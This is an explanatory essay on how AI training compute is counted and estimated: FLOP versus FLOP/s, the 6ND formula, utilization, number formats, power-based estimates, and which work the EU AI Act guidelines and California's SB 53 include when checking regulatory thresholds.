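# Unit and proxy errors in arguments about AI scaling and compute thresholds

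## The chain of quantities from electricity to harm

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Regulators in the EU and the US have used it to identify models that need oversight, because a model's danger is hard to measure and arithmetic can be counted. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 operations. Sacks said this was about 100 times below the compute used for the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Both statements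 could be true, depending on what counts as an operation, which operations each total includes, and which models each speaker had in mind.

Arguments about AI scaling and compute thresholds link seven quantities. Electric power runs chips, which do arithmetic at some speed. That speed, sustained for weeks, determines the total arithmetic used to train a model. More training arithmetic tends to make the model better at predicting text. A model that predicts text well can usually do more, which means it can also do more damage.

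| Quantity | Usual unit | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Watts; megawatts or gigawatts for a data centre | Petrol a fleet of cars burns per hour |
| Chips | A count of processors | Cars in the fleet |
| Speed of computation | FLOP/s | Kilometres per hour |
| Training compute | FLOP | Kilometres driven |
| Pretraining loss | Average error per piece of text; lower is better | Mistakes on a fill-in-the-blank test |
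| Capability | Test scores, or one index built from many tests | What a new employee can get done |
| Harm | No agreed unit | Road accidents |

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is how many of them a chip or a cluster of chips does each second. Multiplying FLOP/s by the running time in seconds gives the total FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through this calculation for the A100, an Nvidia chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running at top speed for a week does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about a year to reach 10^26.

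That last step, from five weeks to a year, is a tenfold increase, even though the exponent rises only from 25 to 26. The exponent counts the zeros after the 1, so each increase of one multiplies the quantity by ten, which scientists call an order of magnitude. 10^27 is therefore a hundred times 10^25. "Below 10^26" also gives only an upper limit, so it covers both 2 × 10^25 and 9 × 10^25, which is more than four times as large. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year since 2010, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

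### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model handles text in tokens, which are chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with those tokens, and training sets their values. Many current models use only some of their total parameters on any one token, and the ones used are called active parameters. A model with 800 billion total parameters that uses an eighth of them at a time has 100 billion active parameters, and the amount of arithmetic per token depends mostly on the active count.

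Training starts with pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more likely. This repeats trillions of times. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because text that a program can predict takes little space to store. Pachocki, who is chief scientist at OpenAI, regards most other methods in AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence this process produces.

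Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts each next token in text it has not seen. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale. That model would have a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss at each token.

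Reinforcement learning (RL) comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a checking program or a second model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more common. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. RL used to account for a small share of training compute. Pretraining made up 90 to 99% of it when legislators drafted the EU AI Act, according to an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and writers from Google DeepMind.

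Inference is running a model after it has been trained. Every answer takes some FLOP, so total inference compute grows with use, whereas the compute for a training run is used only once. A model can also use more inference compute on a hard question by working through it at greater length, which often improves the answer.

These stages enter the chain at different places. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, as Kaplan points out. A training total may or may not include RL. McCandlish's does, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Inference compute is not part of any training total, but it affects what a model can do when it is used, as do the tools that a developer connects to the model, such as a web browser or a place to run code.

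The links near the harm end of the chain are weaker than those near the electricity end. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many of them into one scale. Harm depends on capability but also on factors such as how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, how well hospitals, banks and power grids can withstand an attack, and how many users rely on the model's answers. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call training compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm.

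Even when every link in the chain is strong, the two ends may be only moderately correlated. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of the six links had a correlation of 0.9, which is high by the standards of social science, and that each quantity depended linearly on the one before it and on nothing earlier. The correlation between the first and last quantities would then be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 0.53. The real links are not this uniform, and the first few are closer to engineering than to statistics, but an argument that goes straight from gigawatts to catastrophe is subject to the uncertainty in all of them.

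### Unit errors and proxy errors

People make two kinds of error when they argue along the chain. A unit error is a mistake about what a number measures, such as reading a speedometer as if it were an odometer. A proxy error is using a correct number as evidence for something it doesn't measure, such as judging a driver's skill from an accurate odometer reading.

The most common unit error is leaving out the "per second". An A100's speed is about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and its weekly total is about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so confusing the two makes an estimate wrong by a factor of about 600,000. Executive Order 14110, the now-defunct US order of 2023, made this mistake easier by setting one reporting threshold for the total operations in a training run and another for a computing cluster's capacity per second. The abbreviations are also easy to confuse, since "FLOPs" often means a total and "FLOPS" a speed.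 Heim and Koessler recommend writing "FLOP" for the total.

A subtler error is to treat peak speed as achieved speed. No cluster runs at its advertised peak for weeks, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some of them break. Ten thousand A100s running at peak speed for six weeks would do 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to exceed a 10^25 threshold. If only 40% of that peak went into useful arithmetic for the model, the same run would total 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

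The number of operations a chip can perform in an hour also depends on the number format, because chips work faster with lower-precision numbers. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov said Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, compared with the usual factor of two on older chips. A figure of "10^26 FLOP" alone doesn't specify which format was used.

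Comparing loss per token can also mislead, because developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 24 on a sentence, but one splits it into 12 tokens and the other into 16. The first has a loss of 2 per token and the second 1.5, even though they predict the sentence equally well.

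Finding out what a figure counts and converting it can, in principle, fix all of these errors, but it can't fix proxy errors. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from RL, which pretraining loss does not measure, so measuring the loss more precisely would not have revealed the gap. Similarly, Sacks and McCandlish could agree exactly on every training total and would still have to argue about what a 10^25 FLOP model can do, and to whom.

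### Four tests for a proxy

Using a proxy is reasonable if it is good enough for the job, as when doctors take a patient's temperature to check for illness. Heim and Koessler list six reasons for regulators to use training compute: it tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, is available before a model exists, can be verified by outsiders, and is roughly proportional to what a developer spends. The last concerns who bears the burden of a rule. Most of the others, together with a question about time, can be reduced to four tests that apply to any proxy on the chain.

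A proxy tracks its target across current models if ranking the models by the proxy and by the target gives similar orders. There is evidence that training compute tracks capability, since scaling laws (measured regularities between compute and loss) connect compute to loss, and lower loss tends to come with more capability. But how well a proxy tracks its target depends heavily on the range of models compared, just as age predicts reading skill very well across a primary school but rather badly within one class. A proxy that separates a hobbyist's model from a frontier model thousands of times larger may be close to useless for ranking two frontier models within a factor of three of each other.

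A conversion that fitted last year's models can be wrong for this year's. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI published for its models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone who had used the earlier slope to convert a change in loss into years would have been wrong by that factor within months. Better training methods cause a similar drift for compute, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP. Heim and Koessler expected this shift to be gradual, which would leave regulators time to adjust their figures.

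**Does the measure still work once people are rewarded for changing it?** Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school judged by its exam results, for example, will teach to the exam. Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within a perplexity limit with most of its abilities intact. Compute is harder to game because a developer who trains with less of it generally gets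 a weaker model, an advantage to which Heim and Koessler give heavy weight. Developers could still get around a compute limit by using arithmetic that improves a model but falls outside the official count.

**Can an outsider measure it early enough to act?** Harm fails this test by definition, because no one can count it until it is too late to prevent. Capability does somewhat better, but testers need a finished or nearly finished model. Compute does best of the later links. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the usage without learning how the model works. But the large labs mostly keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's had a downside. Without disclosure, outsiders have to infer the totals from prices and hardware. Nesov had guessed about 3 × 10^26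 FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models, and after McCandlish's statement was reworking the estimate with a figure a quarter as large.

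## Counting operations: what a training total includes and leaves out

Researchers usually estimate a model's training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion active parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

### Where the six comes from

When a model processes a token, it multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the results. Each active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about two operations per active parameter per token.

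The training software then works backwards through the model's layers to find out how to improve the prediction (the backward pass). At each layer it calculates how the error would change if the parameters changed, and how it would change if the layer's inputs changed, which the layer before needs for its own calculations. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter, which brings the total to about six when added to the forward pass's two. Adjusting the parameters adds little, because the software does it once for a large batch of tokens.

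The count also depends on what is treated as one operation. Chips usually carry out a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, and some measuring software counts the pair as one operation. Chip makers count it as two in their speed figures, as does Epoch AI. Mixing the two conventions causes an error of a factor of two.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the others in the text. The number of attention operations per token grows with the length of the text, so a fixed multiple of the parameter count can't account for them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), attention made up only about 2% of the total in the main training of the language model Beam, partly because the developers let tokens interact only within the same document. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) adds an attention term to the formula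 for a model with 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time, and attention makes up 22% of the resulting count.

Regulators can make this mistake too. In a footnote to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission treats attention as negligible if a model has far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. The 8-billion-parameter model passes that test by a factor of more than ten million, yet attention accounts for over a fifth of its arithmetic. The Commission probably meant to use the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token), which is 4,096 here, instead of its parameter count.

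The figure of six operations per parameter also leaves out recomputation. To save memory, training software often discards the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them. If it does this for the whole model, the chips do about eight operations per parameter. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 chips whose apparent utilization rose from 26% to 33% once its engineers counted the repeated work. Most researchers exclude this work because it adds nothing to what the model learns.

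### The hardware method

Someone who doesn't know the parameter or token count can start from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

The first three factors give how many operations the chips could have done at full speed. The fourth, utilization, is the share of those operations that becomes useful arithmetic, and it is the hardest to find out. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30 to 50% for typical large training runs, but recent runs can fall well outside that range. Beam's utilization was 21% when training ran steadily and 18% when its developers included the slow periods after restarts. It dropped to 7.7% in a later stage with texts of up to 512,000 tokens, although some of that drop probably comes from leaving attention out of the count.

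DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 model to try both methods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.788 million hours of use on Nvidia's H800 chips. The first method gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

An H800 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, the chips would have done 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. A training total of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore imply a utilization of about 33%.

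*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek measured a higher utilization, 38.9%. Two small mismatches explain the gap. The 2.788 million hours include 124,000 for later stages of training, but the 14.8 trillion tokens are for pretraining only. Removing those hours raises the estimate to 35%. DeepSeek also counted some of the attention computation, which gives about 250 billion FLOP per token instead of the 222 billion from 6N. Using the higher figure, the pretraining total is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and utilization is 39%, which agrees with the measurement.

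The same paper gives another figure, 43.7%, for the same training setup. A model that predicts the next token compares each token only with earlier ones, but some engineers also count comparisons with later tokens. That convention would put the total at about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even for this unusually well-documented model, people who agree on all the facts can reasonably get totals from 3.3 to 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a spread of about 25%.

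Worse errors come from putting the wrong parameter count into the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters, and using that total instead of the number of active parameters gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's 10^25 threshold. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but only for models that use all of them on every token.

Developers have published some of the same inputs for more recent models. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion pretraining tokens, which works out to 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3.

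### Number formats

The lower-precision formats that make chips faster store each number in fewer bits, so they round more coarsely, like keeping accounts in whole euros instead of cents. DeepSeek did most of its heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which in theory runs twice as fast as 16-bit.

Using the chips' 8-bit peak instead of their 16-bit peak doubles the maximum compute in the hardware method. At the 8-bit peak, DeepSeek's chips could have done about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the implied utilization for the same training run falls from 33% to about 17%. The choice of peak matters most to an outsider who knows only the chip-hours. Applying the usual 30 to 50% utilization to the 16-bit peak gives 3 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about right. Applying it to the 8-bit peak gives 6 to 10 × 10^24, and the top of that range almost reaches the EU threshold.

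A utilization figure is therefore useful only alongside the peak used to calculate it, which isn't always the peak for the training format. *Format-Aware Fusion* measures its 4-bit runs against the 16-bit peak. It also halves Nvidia's advertised 16-bit speed, because the advertised figure assumes a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, applies above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the law firm ZwillGen. Including integers stops a developer from escaping the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. But the phrase doesn't specify a precision, so on its plain meaning a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one. The Commission explicitly tells developers to count all operations equally, and Epoch AI counts them that way in its database.

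If 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, a developer could cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by changing its software, without buying new chips. A cluster that can do 6 × 10^24 operations in a month of 16-bit training could do up to 1.2 × 10^25 in a month of 8-bit training.

Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, seems a better rule than giving low-precision operations less weight. DeepSeek tested its 8-bit method on two smaller models and found a loss within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra mostly in 4-bit, and at three points its engineers copied the model and continued training the copy in 16-bit for 74 billion tokens. The loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. These tests were short compared with the full run of 20 trillion tokens, so they don't show exactly how a full 16-bit run would have ended. But if a law counted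 each 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, Nemotron's total could fall from 6.6 × 10^24 operations to as little as 1.7 × 10^24, even though it looks like nearly the same model that 16-bit training would have produced.

### Which work counts in law

The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. For the 10^25 threshold, a developer should generally add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including everything that directly changed its parameters. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, only the compute that directly changed the parameters counts, so the same model can have two different totals under the guidelines.

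6ND leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text written by another model), which can be large. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens while preparing data for the Trinity models. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter. If the generating model had 100 billion active parameters (an invented figure), 8 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. With 10 billion active parameters, it would take a tenth of that.

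The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is private, including samples the developer discards. A developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If the data is publicly accessible, the developer can leave that compute out, because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. Nvidia, for example, is releasing synthetic datasets it made for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

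Compute used in failed experiments mostly doesn't count toward the total. The Commission excludes compute that improved a model only through lessons its developers learned, which appears to cover an abandoned training run. If the developer starts the next run from the abandoned run's parameters, the compute used to produce them counts. Developers can also leave out compute for safety testing, recomputation, training the models that score answers during RL, and training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from.

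RL itself counts because it changes the parameters. The guidelines don't specifically cover the attempts a model generates during RL, but these are effectively private synthetic data, so by the same logic they would count too, including the failed ones.

SB 53 is much less detailed. Its total covers initial training and later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. RL on an existing model fits the description of a modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or recomputation.

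The two systems also differ when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission normally treats the modifier as responsible for a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. A modifier who can't find or estimate that total uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is in the EU's highest-risk class.

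SB 53 has no such fraction. If a company uses 2 × 10^24 operations to fine-tune another developer's 9.9 × 10^25-operation model, the cumulative total passes 10^26, even though the company performed only 2% of the operations. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model.

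### One project on both sides of a line

Suppose that a company builds a model and its chips do the following work.

| Work | FLOP | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run, with 75 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens | 8.1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic text with a 100-billion-parameter model | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| RL, including the model's attempts | 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
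| An earlier pretraining run that the company abandoned | 2.0 × 10^24 | Probably not |
| Recomputation to save memory in the final run | 2.7 × 10^24 | No |

The chips did 1.5 × 10^25 operations altogether. The official total is 1.06 × 10^25, which is 6% above the 10^25 threshold. The 6ND estimate for pretraining alone is 8.1 × 10^24, which is 19% below it.

The company can get below the threshold without changing the finished model. If it publishes the synthetic text, the total drops to 9.6 × 10^24. It could also release the model before RL and leave that stage to an independent company that knows the original total. The original model's total would then be 9.1 × 10^24, and the second company's 1.5 × 10^24 would be well below a third of that, so under the Commission's usual test neither company would have a model above the threshold. Hiring a contractor wouldn't work, because the Commission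 includes work done on the developer's behalf. The Commission can also put a model in the higher-risk class on other grounds, so neither approach is guaranteed to keep the model out of that class.

A project ten times as large would run into the same problem in California. Pretraining and RL would total 9.6 × 10^25 operations, below SB 53's threshold of 10^26, but including the synthetic data would raise the total to 1.06 × 10^26. Which total is correct depends on whether generating training data is part of "training", and the law's definition doesn't settle that.

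### Before the run and after it

The Commission expects an estimate before the large pretraining run begins, because by then the developer has had to plan the run and reserve the chips. If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is under, the developer must keep tracking the total while it develops the model, since it may later do more RL than it planned.

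The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, although it wants them to two significant figures. For the invented project, with a true total of 1.06 × 10^25 operations, an estimate within that margin could be anywhere from about 8.2 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25. For a model this close to the threshold, the permitted error is larger than the difference that most disputes over what to include would make to the total.

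Outsiders have much less information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Voluntary disclosure can also be too coarse for a legal threshold. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers reveal about pretraining, uses a standard under which compute is reported to one significant figure. At that precision, the invented project's 9.6 × 10^24 and 1.06 × 10^25 would both appear as 1 × 10^25.

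When a developer publishes nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

Epoch AI groups its estimates by how much it had to assume, and gives each group a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Even a confident estimate of 5 × 10^24 FLOP therefore has a range of 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25, which includes the EU threshold. A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^25 has a range of about 10^24 to 9 × 10^26, which includes both the EU and California thresholds. Epoch AI classes its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because it relies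 on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the training run.

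## Power and chips as a stand-in for compute

A company can keep its training totals secret, but it can't easily hide a data centre. Satellite photos show the cooling equipment, permits list the backup generators, and owners often announce a site's size in gigawatts. Outsiders can convert that power into an estimate of the compute behind one model:

C = facility power ÷ all-in power per chip × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds × share of the site doing the run

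Dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. The hardware method then converts that number into an estimate of compute, with an added factor for chips that were used for other work.

Suppose a site has 1 GW for its computing equipment, all of it Nvidia H100s that need 1.4 kW each. That is enough for about 714,000 chips. An H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP/s, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 35% utilization, the whole site would do:

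714,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP

If the run uses a tenth of the site, the total is 1.9 × 10^26 operations. A run using the whole site would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 in about 11 hours and California's 10^26 in less than five days.

The H100 dates from 2022. Its successor, the B200, needs about 2.1 kW in Nvidia's GB200 servers and is 2.53 times as fast, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The same gigawatt could power about 478,000 B200s, which would perform 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a 90-day run. That is about 70% more computation than the H100s would perform, with a third fewer chips.

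Nvidia's product names can cause a twofold error in chip counts. Strictly, a GB200 is a pair of B200s on one board, so "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 chips or 100,000. Epoch AI finds that people in the industry usually mean the individual chips.

### What a gigawatt includes

AI chips account for only about 40% of a data centre's peak power. Epoch AI estimates that a server needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips, because it also contains ordinary processors and networking parts. Equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, multiplies that figure by 1.14, giving the IT power. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply the IT power by up to 1.4, giving the facility power. A B200 rated at 1.2 kW therefore needs up to about 2.9 kW at the site's grid connection.

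The example's 1.4 kW per H100 covers only IT power. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 40%, for a total of about 1.7 to 2.0 kW. If the announced gigawatt was for the whole facility, the site would have only about 510,000 to 595,000 H100s, and the 90-day total would fall from 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP to between 1.4 × 10^27 and 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP.

Companies don't always say which kind of power they mean. OpenAI disclosed that its computing capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that these figures are IT power. On that basis it estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If the figures were facility power, the estimate would be just over 1 million.

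Spending offers a check on this estimate. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, which at market prices implies 1.64 million H100s, very close to the estimate from power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. For Anthropic, the two methods give very different results. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips, or OpenAI may have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

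Capacity also differs from consumption. The average data centre in Epoch AI's database draws 60 to 80% of its capacity, because some equipment is idle or under repair. If the example site's electricity bill showed an average draw of 700 MW, dividing that by 1.4 kW would give 500,000 chips instead of 714,000.

The largest gap is often between announced and operating capacity. OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was running in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned capacity in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), at 2,263 MW, but it wasn't among the five largest operating sites that November. Using an announced figure for a model trained today could easily make the compute estimate several times too high.

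Even an operating site's power is usually an estimate. Epoch AI expects its figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Its researchers once calculated that a building at Fairwater Wisconsin used 1.5 GW, which was implausible for its size. They later found that they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another.

### Why a fixed power cap loosens

Chips do more arithmetic per watt with each generation. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of the leading chips doubled about every two years. An H100 does up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s per watt, counting only the chip's own power.

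Newer data on whole sites fit the same rate. According to Epoch AI, since mid-2024 the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months (2.3 times a year) and the record for computing capacity every seven (3.3 times a year), so computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4 times a year. For OpenAI's fleet, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that power grew 9.5 times and computing capacity about 17 times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, a slightly smaller efficiency gain of about a third each year. These figures don't independently confirm the trend, because Epoch AI often infers computing capacity from power and the specifications of the chips it thinks a company is using.

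If efficiency keeps growing at 40% a year, a law that caps a site at 1 GW would allow five times as much computation after five years and ten times as much after seven. To hold the permitted computation steady, legislators would have to cut the power limit by about 29% every year. Under a fixed limit, computation would rise in steps as owners installed new chips, and it would rise faster if developers also moved to number formats with fewer bits.

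Efficiency also differs between sites at any one time, so ranking them by power gives a different order from ranking them by computing capacity. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates from late 2026. H100-equivalents express a chip's speed as a multiple of the H100's, measured here in peak 8-bit FLOP/s.

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
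| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-largest computing capacity, because it uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient than Nvidia's B200s. A power cap would therefore be stricter for Amazon than for a company that buys from Nvidia. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 1.5 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, a third more than the figure in the table.

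*Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better efficiency accounts for only a small part of that growth, because developers have also used many more chips and trained for longer. A power cap would still restrict the number of chips at a site.

### How companies divide their compute

The share of chips used for a single training run is the hardest factor to estimate from outside. A data centre can run many jobs at once for several customers, and AI companies need chips for experiments and serving users as well as for training the models they release.

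OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on cloud compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that about $5 billion went to research and development and $1.8 billion to inference. The final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost about $0.5 billion, or 7% of the total. The rest of the R&D budget paid for work such as smaller trial runs, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

These figures depend on some guesswork and on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. The documents spread $1 billion a year of research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two. Epoch AI also estimated that the final training run for GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilization, that is 1.1 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

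Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure relies heavily on a rough estimate for its video models, and falls to 12.2% without those models. A company that is catching up might spend less on experiments because it can copy what worked for the leaders, but three companies are too few to show whether that happens.

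All of these are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP could differ. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a final run that costs 10% of the R&D budget probably accounts for more than 10% of the FLOP.

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. If final runs still took a tenth of R&D spending, which is only a guess, they used about 5% of the company's compute that year. But a single 90-day run that used 5% of a year's compute would occupy about 20% of the chips while it lasted. Applying the conversion to a short run requires the 20% figure, and using 5% instead would make the estimate wrong by a factor of four.

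The size of a company's fleet is therefore weak evidence about its largest model. A company with 2 GW could use most of it to answer users' questions while a company with 1 GW trains a bigger model. Better disclosure would help. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing jobs and publish a breakdown every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. Its sample breakdown, which uses made-up numbers, gives 64% to research that improves capabilities.

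### Why one number can't describe a chip

Counting chips is a poor way to measure computing capacity because chips differ so much. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing capacity of those shipments doubled. The 800,000 chips it shipped were equivalent to about 2 million H100s.

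H100-equivalents fix that problem, but the conversion depends on the number format. An H100 is 2 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, while Nesov's figure for Nvidia's Rubin chips is 4.4 times. If that figure is right, each Rubin chip is worth 2.2 times as many H100s when compared by 8-bit speed as when compared by 16-bit speed.

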